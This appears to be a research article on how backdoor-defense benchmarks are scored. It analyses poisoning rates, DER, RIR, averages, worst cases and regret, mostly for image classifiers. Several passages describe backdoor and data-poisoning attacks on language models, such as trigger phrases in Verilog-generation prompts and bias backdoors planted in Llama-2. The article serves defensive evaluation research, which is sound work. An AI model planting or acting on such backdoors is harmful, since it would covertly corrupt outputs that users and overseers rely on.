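Some combinations of attack and poisoning rate don't exist, and in others the attack barely works, so an ideal experiment with every attack at every rate isn't possible. The table gives the ASR, in percent, that Min and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 before any defense.

| Attack | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 100 | 100 |
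| LC | 100 | 99.2 | 100 |
| SIG | 99.4 | 92.7 | 93.8 |
| Blended | 99.8 | 98.1 | 92.5 |
| SSBA | 97.4 | 79.5 | 50.2 |
| WaNet | 96.2 | 70.1 | 16.6 |

At a 0.5% poisoning rate, WaNet's attack success rate (ASR) is about 17% with no defense. A defense that lowers the ASR to 1% therefore removes 16 percentage points for WaNet, compared with 99 for BadNets.

Weak attacks can make a defense seem less sensitive to the poisoning rate. FT+SAM's average ASR over all six attacks rises from 12% at the 5% rate to 37% at the 0.5% rate. Without the two weak attacks, SSBA and WaNet, it rises from 16% to 55%. FT+SAM left both below 2% ASR at the 0.5% rate, but this doesn't show whether it would have removed stronger versions.

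Benchmarks usually keep the trigger's strength fixed, but a real attacker who can poison only a few images could compensate with a stronger trigger. In *WaNet*, the attack's success rises with the strength of the warp until it levels off near 100%. Testers could strengthen the trigger at low poisoning rates too, but they would then be comparing a strong warp at 0.5% with a mild one at 5%. The attacks may also differ in their training schedules.

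At high poisoning rates, some clean-label attacks are impossible because the target class has too few images, as happened with Narcissus on CIFAR-100. Even when a clean-label attack is possible, it can alter a different share of the target class than a dirty-label attack at the same rate. At a 5% rate on CIFAR-10, LC alters half of the target class, while a dirty-label attack that poisons only other classes alters none of the target class's original images.

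Which attacks are usable also depends on the dataset. On GTSRB, Min and colleagues left out LC because its attack success rate stayed below 10%, and they ran SIG only at poisoning rates between 0.15% and 0.4%. On MNIST, Abad and colleagues found that AdvDoor succeeded less than 6% of the time and Narcissus less than 0.2%. Dunnett and colleagues dropped LIRA after it performed poorly in early tests.

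To measure the effect of the poisoning rate, a tester can use only attacks that work at every rate in the comparison. On CIFAR-10, BadNets, Blended, SIG and LC all work between 0.5% and 5%. To measure the effect of the attack, the tester can choose a rate at which all the attacks work, such as 5% on CIFAR-10. Fewer attacks are usable on Tiny ImageNet, where only BadNets, Blended and SSBA installed a working backdoor in Min and colleagues' tests with a Swin transformer. All three change the labels, so those tests can't show how clean-label attacks would affect the ranking.

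## Summarizing a defense over many rates and attacks

A benchmark that varies both the attack and the poisoning rate produces hundreds of results for each defense. A defender who knows neither the attack nor the rate needs a way to summarize them. Most researchers average a single score over all conditions, so the ranking depends on the score, the averaging method and the conditions tested, as well as on the defenses.

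### The defense effectiveness rating

Zhu and colleagues introduced the defense effectiveness rating (DER) together with FT-SAM, and Wu and colleagues adopted it for *BackdoorBench*:

DER = [max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔCA) + 1] / 2.

ΔASR is the fall in attack success rate (ASR) and ΔCA is the fall in clean accuracy, both written as fractions. A defense that removes a fully effective backdoor without lowering clean accuracy scores 1, and one that leaves the model unchanged scores 0.5. Scores below 0.5 mean clean accuracy fell by more than ASR did.

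DER gives a point of ASR and a point of clean accuracy the same weight. If an attack always succeeds without a defense, a defense that reduces ASR to 20% with no loss of clean accuracy scores 0.9. A defense that removes the backdoor completely but loses 20 points of clean accuracy gets the same score, although most users would prefer one of these models to the other.

The formula also penalizes defenses too little for ruining the model. Suppose a defense replaces a CIFAR-10 classifier that has 94% clean accuracy and a backdoor that always works with a program that answers "cat" to every image. If the attacker's target is "bird", ASR falls from 100% to 0% and clean accuracy falls to 10%, so DER is (1 − 0.84 + 1)/2 = 0.58. The penalty can't exceed the model's original accuracy, so ruining the model lowers the score less on harder datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, where Wu and colleagues' clean PreAct-ResNet18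 reached 57.8% accuracy, the same replacement scores 0.71.

Researchers still rank defenses by their average DER. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) reports DER averaged over attacks, but its printed formula swaps the two terms and puts the 1 in the wrong place. The printed formula cannot exceed 0.5, so the paper's score of 98.39% against Blended on CIFAR-10 must come from a different formula, presumably the usual one.

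### Weak attacks cap the score

A defense can't lower the ASR by more than its starting value, so DER can't exceed (1 + ASR before the defense)/2. Two of Min and colleagues' results for adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) on CIFAR-10 show how much this limit matters.

| | WaNet, 0.5% poisoning | LC, 1% poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| ASR before ANP | 16.56% | 99.16% |
| ASR after ANP | 0.43% | 4.18% |
| Share of the attack removed | 97% | 96% |
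| DER | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| Highest possible DER | 0.58 | 1.00 |

ANP left a lower ASR against WaNet, removed a slightly larger share of the attack, and reduced clean accuracy less. Yet its DER is far lower, and no better than that of the program that always outputs "cat".

The cap also distorts averages over poisoning rates. Across the six attacks that Min and colleagues ran at all three rates, the average ASR without a defense was 98.8% at 5% poisoning, 89.9% at 1% and 75.5% at 0.5%. A perfect defense would therefore have an average DER of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.88, respectively, so it would appear to get worse as the poisoning rate falls.

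The score also depends more on clean accuracy when the attack is weak. Against WaNet at 0.5% poisoning, removing the attack completely offsets a loss of at most 16.6 points of clean accuracy. A defense that removes the attack but loses 17 points scores slightly lower than one that does nothing, so clean accuracy largely determines how the defenses rank in that condition.

The problem extends to language models. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defends models that write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. The method generates code from the user's full request and from a stripped version that keeps only the functional requirements. When the two versions lead to different predictions, it gives more weight to the stripped one, because attackers tend to put triggers in phrases that don't affect what the chip does. Without the defense, average ASR was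 45.5% at a 1% poisoning rate and 97.0% at 10%. The defense kept it below 5% at both rates. Ignoring any loss of ordinary performance, DER would be at most 0.73 at the lower rate and at least 0.96 at the higher one, almost entirely because the undefended attack succeeded more often at the higher rate.

### A small lead at 0.1%

The cap makes the results of Keenan and colleagues hard to interpret. Their detector led the best earlier method by about 0.10 in average DER at a 5% poisoning rate, but by only 0.04 at 0.1% (0.63 versus 0.59). The smaller lead makes it look as if the detector loses most of its advantage when there is little poison.

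A variant that examines all the test inputs together scored 0.70 at the 0.1% rate, so the cap on the average must be at least that high, and the attacks must have had an average ASR of at least 40% before any defense. Doing nothing scores 0.5, so the variant gained 0.20, the main detector 0.13 and the earlier method 0.09. The main detector's lead over the earlier method was about a fifth of the variant's gain at both the 0.1% rate and the 5% rate, where the variant scored 0.97.

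The detector's advantage may therefore have shrunk only because the range of possible scores did. But the true cap at 0.1% could be well above 0.70, in which case all the methods missed a large part of the attacks. We would need the undefended ASR at that rate to tell which explanation is right. Keenan and colleagues observe that every method improved as the poisoning rate rose, but stronger attacks alone would produce some of that improvement.

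Keenan and colleagues also gave the detectors, including their own, an advantage by choosing the threshold with the highest DER, which a defender without triggered inputs can't do. A threshold that rejects nothing scores 0.5, so a detector tuned this way can't score lower. ABL had no such minimum and scored 0.12 against one attack on CIFAR-10, which means that clean accuracy fell by at least 75 points.

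One way around the cap is to report the share of the attack that the defense removed. This works for strong attacks but becomes unstable for weak ones, because even a clean model assigns a few triggered images to the target class. Another is to leave out models in which the backdoor barely works. In some comparisons, Xu and colleagues count only models with an undefended ASR of at least 90%. In Min and colleagues' grid of six attacks and three rates, that rule would drop SSBA and WaNet at 1% and 0.5%, which are four of the 18 conditions. ANP's average ASR would rise from 8.1% to 10.3% and I-BAU's from 21.7% to 27.3%.

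The remaining ASR is enough to judge how dangerous a repaired model is, and by that measure a weak attack is a small danger. The share of ASR removed is more useful for judging how well the defense works.

### Averages over datasets

Keenan and colleagues' results at the 5% rate also show how an overall average can favor a defense that rarely comes first. The table gives the average DER for five of the seven earlier methods. STRIP, a detector, blends each input with clean images and flags the input if the model's prediction hardly changes.

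| Defense | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet | All 25 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.780 | 0.873 | 0.824 | 0.863 | 0.833 |
| ANP | 0.931 | 0.758 | 0.896 | 0.593 | 0.800 |
| I-BAU | 0.879 | 0.833 | 0.886 | 0.514 | 0.782 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.568 | 0.878 | 0.847 | 0.832 | 0.773 |
| ABL | 0.551 | 0.827 | 0.491 | 0.828 | 0.669 |

STRIP has the highest overall average but leads on only one dataset. ANP leads on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but comes last on CIFAR-100 and does badly on Tiny ImageNet. On Tiny ImageNet, ANP and I-BAU both score below 0.71, which a defender could get by replacing the model with one that always gives the same answer, assuming the attack always worked before the defense.

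Neural Cleanse averaged 0.568 on CIFAR-10 because it worked very well against one attack and did little or nothing against the other six. It scored 0.959 against SSBA, 0.519 against TrojanNN and exactly 0.500 against the other five. An unchanged model also scores 0.500, so the method probably flagged no class in those five cases. A reader who saw only the average might expect a modest improvement against every attack.

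### Means, medians and worst cases

Averaging ASR instead of DER avoids the cap, but it doesn't settle which defense is best. Min and colleagues tested seven methods in 19 conditions on CIFAR-10. The table shows three of them.

| Defense | Mean ASR | Worst ASR |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | 7.90% | 98.17% |
| FE-tuning | 11.75% | 64.97% |
| NGF | 15.00% | 59.08% |

The mean and worst-case columns rank the defenses in opposite orders. ANP has the lowest mean because it removed nearly every backdoor, and the highest worst case because it failed almost completely against LC at a 0.5% poisoning rate. That one result contributes 5.2 of the 7.9 points in its mean. ANP's median ASR of 1.4% describes its usual performance well but does not reflect the failure.

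Feature shift tuning (FST) beats all three on both measures. Its 19 results average 0.52%, so they add up to less than 10%, and none can be higher than that.

The worst case is a fragile summary because it depends on a single condition and, in this table, a single run. Without LC at 0.5%, ANP's worst ASR would be about 12% and ANP would lead on both measures, while the figures for FE-tuning and NGF would stay the same. Adding conditions can also raise a defense's worst ASR but never lower it, so a defense tested in 100 conditions will tend to look less reliable than an equally good one tested in ten.

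Counting successes is less sensitive to one extreme value. ANP left an ASR below 20% in 18 of the 19 conditions, and I-BAU did so in 13. But the 20% threshold is arbitrary, and ASRs of 21% and 98% both count equally as failures.

Dunnett and colleagues compared defenses by median and spread, which summarize thousands of results better than a mean does. Backdoor defenses often either remove a backdoor or leave it intact, so ASR tends to be near 0% or 100%. A defense that fails in 40% of conditions can therefore still have a median ASR close to zero. A high percentile, such as the ASR a defense stays below in 90% of conditions, would show these failures without depending on the single worst result.

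Readers also need the individual results to catch mistakes. Min and colleagues reported an incorrect mean of 54.46% for I-BAU with a standard deviation of 143.15, which is impossible because 19 numbers between 0 and 100 can't have a standard deviation above about 51. The standard deviation of the individual results is about 26.

### Consistency without quality

Abad and colleagues propose a score for how consistently a defense works across datasets, the mean absolute difference score (MADS). They run the same experiment, with the same attack, rate and architecture, on each dataset in a set D. If ASR(e, i) is the result of experiment e on dataset i, and μ(e) is its average over the datasets, then

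MADS = average over all e and i of |ASR(e, i) − μ(e)|.

A lower MADS means ASR changes less from one dataset to another. If a defense leaves an ASR of 0% on two datasets and 60% on a third, the mean is 20%, the deviations are 20, 20 and 40 points, and MADS is 26.7. A defense that leaves an ASR of 95% on all three has a MADS of 0, the best possible score, even though it is worse on every dataset.

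Only Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB scored near zero in Abad and colleagues' experiments. Abad and colleagues note that on ImageNet-1K, the first two reduced clean accuracy to almost nothing and PDB failed completely. MADS doesn't measure clean accuracy, and it can't distinguish a defense that always works from one that never does.

The same calculation could measure consistency across poisoning rates, but it would have the same flaw. On Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 averages, the mean absolute deviation over the four rates is 11.5 points for BadExpert and 21.2 for Metasift. BadExpert scores as about twice as consistent because its ASR starts at 67% and has little room to rise, but it leaves a higher ASR than Metasift at every rate.

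For repeated runs, Abad and colleagues recommend reporting the mean with a measure of spread, such as the standard deviation, the interquartile range or the coefficient of variation. The coefficient of variation is a poor choice for ASR because it divides the standard deviation by the mean. A defense that leaves a mean ASR of 1% with a standard deviation of 1% has a coefficient of 1, while one that leaves 95% with a standard deviation of 5% has a coefficient of about 0.05. Measures of spread are useful only alongside a measure of how much of the backdoor remains.

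### Whether the model recovers the right answer

DER gives full credit even when the repaired model assigns triggered images to another wrong class. Wu and colleagues therefore added the robust improvement rate (RIR), which replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in robust accuracy:

RIR = [max(0, rise in robust accuracy) − max(0, ΔCA) + 1] / 2.

DER and RIR can differ widely. In the test where SAU removed BadNets but the model classified only 6.3% of triggered images correctly, DER would have been almost 1 and RIR about 0.53 if clean accuracy had stayed the same.

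The right score depends on how the model is used. If a face-recognition system unlocks a door for the attacker's target person, a defense that stops the system from identifying others as that person removes most of the danger. But a car is still unsafe if the defense only makes it mistake a triggered stop sign for a yield sign instead of a speed-limit sign.

RIR also has caps. A weak attack leaves little to improve, because the model already classifies most triggered images correctly. The cap also depends on the dataset, since a repaired model can hardly do better on triggered images than on ordinary ones. A perfect repair scores about 0.79 on Tiny ImageNet, where clean accuracy is 57.8%, and about 0.97 on CIFAR-10, where it is 93.7%. Averaging RIR over datasets therefore mixes the difficulty of the task with the quality of the defense.

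### Accuracy costs and the training schedule

The accuracy half of DER also depends on how the attacked model was trained. Training usually ends with a much lower learning rate, which lets the weights settle and raises accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that *BackdoorBench* never lowers the learning rate for WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware. The original code for these attacks trains for 600 to 1,000 epochs and first lowers the learning rate at epoch 100. *BackdoorBench* keeps that schedule but stops training at epoch 100.

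The resulting models start with unusually low clean accuracy. Fine-tuning them finishes the training that the benchmark cut short, so their accuracy rises and the defense's accuracy loss appears negative. DER counts that negative loss as zero. Xu and colleagues found this in 13 of the 15 public leaderboard entries they examined for the three undertrained attacks, and in none of the 25 for five normally trained ones.

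To test whether removing the backdoor contributed to the gain, Xu and colleagues trained a twin of each poisoned model. The twins used the same settings and random seed but at most ten poisoned images, too few to install a backdoor. Xu and colleagues then ran the same defenses on the twins. The table shows the average change in the twins' clean accuracy, in percentage points, after fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD.

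| Settings | Learning rate never falls | Learning rate falls |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet | +1.84 | −0.78 |
| BadNets | +2.08 | −0.50 |

The sign depends on the schedule, whichever attack's settings the twin uses. Someone who receives an undertrained model does benefit, but the gain comes from further training and would appear without any backdoor.

Some researchers have credited their defense with preserving clean accuracy when that result depended on undertrained models. Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that propose defenses and found this mistake in two, which propose the methods TSBD and CGD. They then reran both methods on models attacked with WaNet. On undertrained models, clean accuracy rose by 1.1 points with TSBD and by 2.4 with CGD. On matching models trained with a normal schedule, it fell by 2.6 and 0.4 points.

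The training schedule matters for comparisons across attacks, since a benchmark with many undertrained models makes fine-tuning appear to reduce clean accuracy less than it does. It matters much less for rankings within one attack, where every defense starts from the same model. Xu and colleagues recalculated DER using the accuracy of the BadNets twin as the starting point for every attack, and none of the 28 pairs of defenses changed order. The effect on DER is also small, because a one-point change in clean accuracy changes it by only 0.005.

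The poisoning rate can also change the model's accuracy before any defense is applied. When Xu and colleagues raised the rate for BadNets from 5% to 20%, the measured accuracy loss from each of the eight defenses fell, because the poisoned model started out less accurate. They expected the same for Blended and LF, but the loss didn't fall in any of their four comparisons for those attacks.

Twins also show what a defense costs when there is no backdoor to remove. Under the BadNets settings, plain fine-tuning cost the twin 0.13 points of clean accuracy, SAU 2.7 and I-BAU 5.7. ABL cost 33 points. If a downloaded model has a backdoor with probability p, the expected cost is

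(1 − p) × cost on a clean model + p × cost on a backdoored model.

On models backdoored with BadNets, fine-tuning lost 1.0 point and I-BAU lost 3.9. If the probability p that a model is backdoored is 5%, the expected loss is about 0.2 points for fine-tuning and 5.6 for I-BAU. Testing only poisoned models, as some benchmarks do, is equivalent to setting p to 1. For BadNets, Xu and colleagues found four pairs of defenses whose order by expected loss reversed when p was below 0.24, but none of these reversals held for WaNet or Blended.

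### Which conditions should count

Every average weights the conditions, even if the researcher never chose the weights. A plain mean over poisoning rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10% weights them equally, as if a 10% attack were as likely as a 0.1% one. The weights are better based on the threat that a defender faces.

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of attacker. One adds poisoned examples to someone else's training data and has to keep the rate low, typically at 5% or less, to avoid notice. The other builds the model and can poison any share of the data. Das and colleagues tested rates of 5%, 33%, 50% and 100% on Llama-2-7b-chat, using attacks that make the model give biased answers on a topic.

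The poisoning rate changed which attack was stronger. A separate language model scored how negative the answers about OpenAI were, from 0 to 1, and the model without a backdoor scored 0.13. Ordinary fine-tuning on negative answers raised the score to 0.15 at a 5% rate and 0.58 at 100%. Virtual prompt injection, a second attack that trains on answers written by GPT-4, scored 0.51 at 5% and 0.49 at 100%. In a benchmark limited to 5%, the first attack would have looked almost harmless.

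A malicious builder can use a high poisoning rate but may do better with a low one. In Min and colleagues' tests, plain fine-tuning removed BadNets at a 10% poisoning rate but not at 1%, so a builder who expected the user to fine-tune the model would choose the lower rate. The evaluation should therefore include low rates for both kinds of attacker, provided that the attack works at those rates. High rates matter mainly for malicious builders.

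This affects the families of defense differently. Sample separation needs the training data, so it mainly protects against people who poison someone else's data, and its results at a 20% poisoning rate should carry little weight. In Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 averages, Spectral Signatures leaves a mean ASR of 70.0% over all four rates, slightly worse than Scale-Up's 68.3%. Over 0.5% and 1%, Spectral Signatures is slightly better, at 52.5% against 55.5%. Purification has to cover the whole range of rates, because someone who downloads a model can't rule out either attacker.

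### Expected loss, worst case and regret

Once the conditions are fixed, a defender who can estimate how likely each one is can calculate an expected ASR. Suppose LC is the only threat and the poisoning rate is either 1% or 0.5%, with probability q for the lower rate. ANP leaves an ASR of 4.18% at 1% and 98.17% at 0.5%, and FE-tuning leaves 64.97% and 22.66%. The two are equally good when

4.18(1 − q) + 98.17q = 64.97(1 − q) + 22.66q,

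which gives q = 0.45. ANP is the better choice if the lower rate is less likely than that, and FE-tuning if it is more likely. No benchmark can supply q, but the calculation shows how sure a defender has to be.

Assigning probabilities to conditions makes less sense when the attacker knows the defense, because the attacker will choose the condition in which it fails. The right summary is then the worst case among the conditions the attacker can bring about. In an intermediate case, where the attacker can choose the rate but has only one kind of trigger, the defender can take the worst rate for each attack and average over the attacks. For the six attacks that Min and colleagues ran at three rates, this gives an ASR of about 21% for ANP and 38% for I-BAU.

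A defense's worst-case ASR can come from a condition in which every defense does badly. Regret corrects for this by subtracting the ASR of the best available defense in each condition. A large regret means the defender could have done much better with another defense. The table leaves out FST and covers nine of Min and colleagues' conditions: BadNets, Blended, SSBA, SIG and LC at a 5% poisoning rate, and Blended and LC at 1% and 0.5%.

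| Defense | Mean ASR | Worst ASR | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 13.9 | 98.2 | 75.5 |
| FE-tuning | 20.7 | 65.0 | 60.8 |
| NGF | 23.2 | 59.1 | 54.9 |
| FT+SAM | 24.9 | 84.4 | 61.7 |
| I-BAU | 34.7 | 85.0 | 83.1 |
| FT-init | 59.7 | 96.2 | 85.7 |

ANP has a higher worst ASR than I-BAU, but its largest regret is smaller. ANP's worst result came against LC at a 0.5% poisoning rate, where even the best of the six defenses left an ASR of 22.7%. I-BAU's worst result came against SIG at 5%, where ANP left an ASR of only 1.9%.

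Adding a defense to the comparison can change how the others rank by regret. For example, FST left an ASR of 1.7% against LC at 0.5%. Including FST raises ANP's largest regret to 96.5 points, while I-BAU's can't exceed 85.0, its worst ASR, so I-BAU moves ahead of ANP. Regret is therefore most useful for choosing among a fixed list of defenses that the defender could run.

### Publishing the full grid

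No single summary suits both a company that filters its own data and a person who downloads a finished model. If researchers publish the result for every combination of defense, attack and rate, each reader can drop the conditions that don't apply and weight the rest. Each result needs to include the attack success rate, clean accuracy and robust accuracy before and after the defense.

Published grids have helped researchers find errors and patterns that an average would have hidden. Keenan and colleagues noticed that the *BackdoorBench* leaderboard lists identical ASR and clean accuracy at 0.1% and 1% poisoning for three attacks on Tiny ImageNet, which points to a data entry error. They also couldn't reproduce the published ASR for BadNets and left that attack out. Xu and colleagues used the same leaderboard to show that models attacked with WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware had the lowest clean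 accuracy in 30 of 31 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at rates up to 5%.

A full grid of results is too large to read at a glance, and researchers can still choose a flattering summary of it afterwards. They can reduce that risk by stating, before they run the defenses, which attacker they assume, which conditions count and how they will summarize the results.
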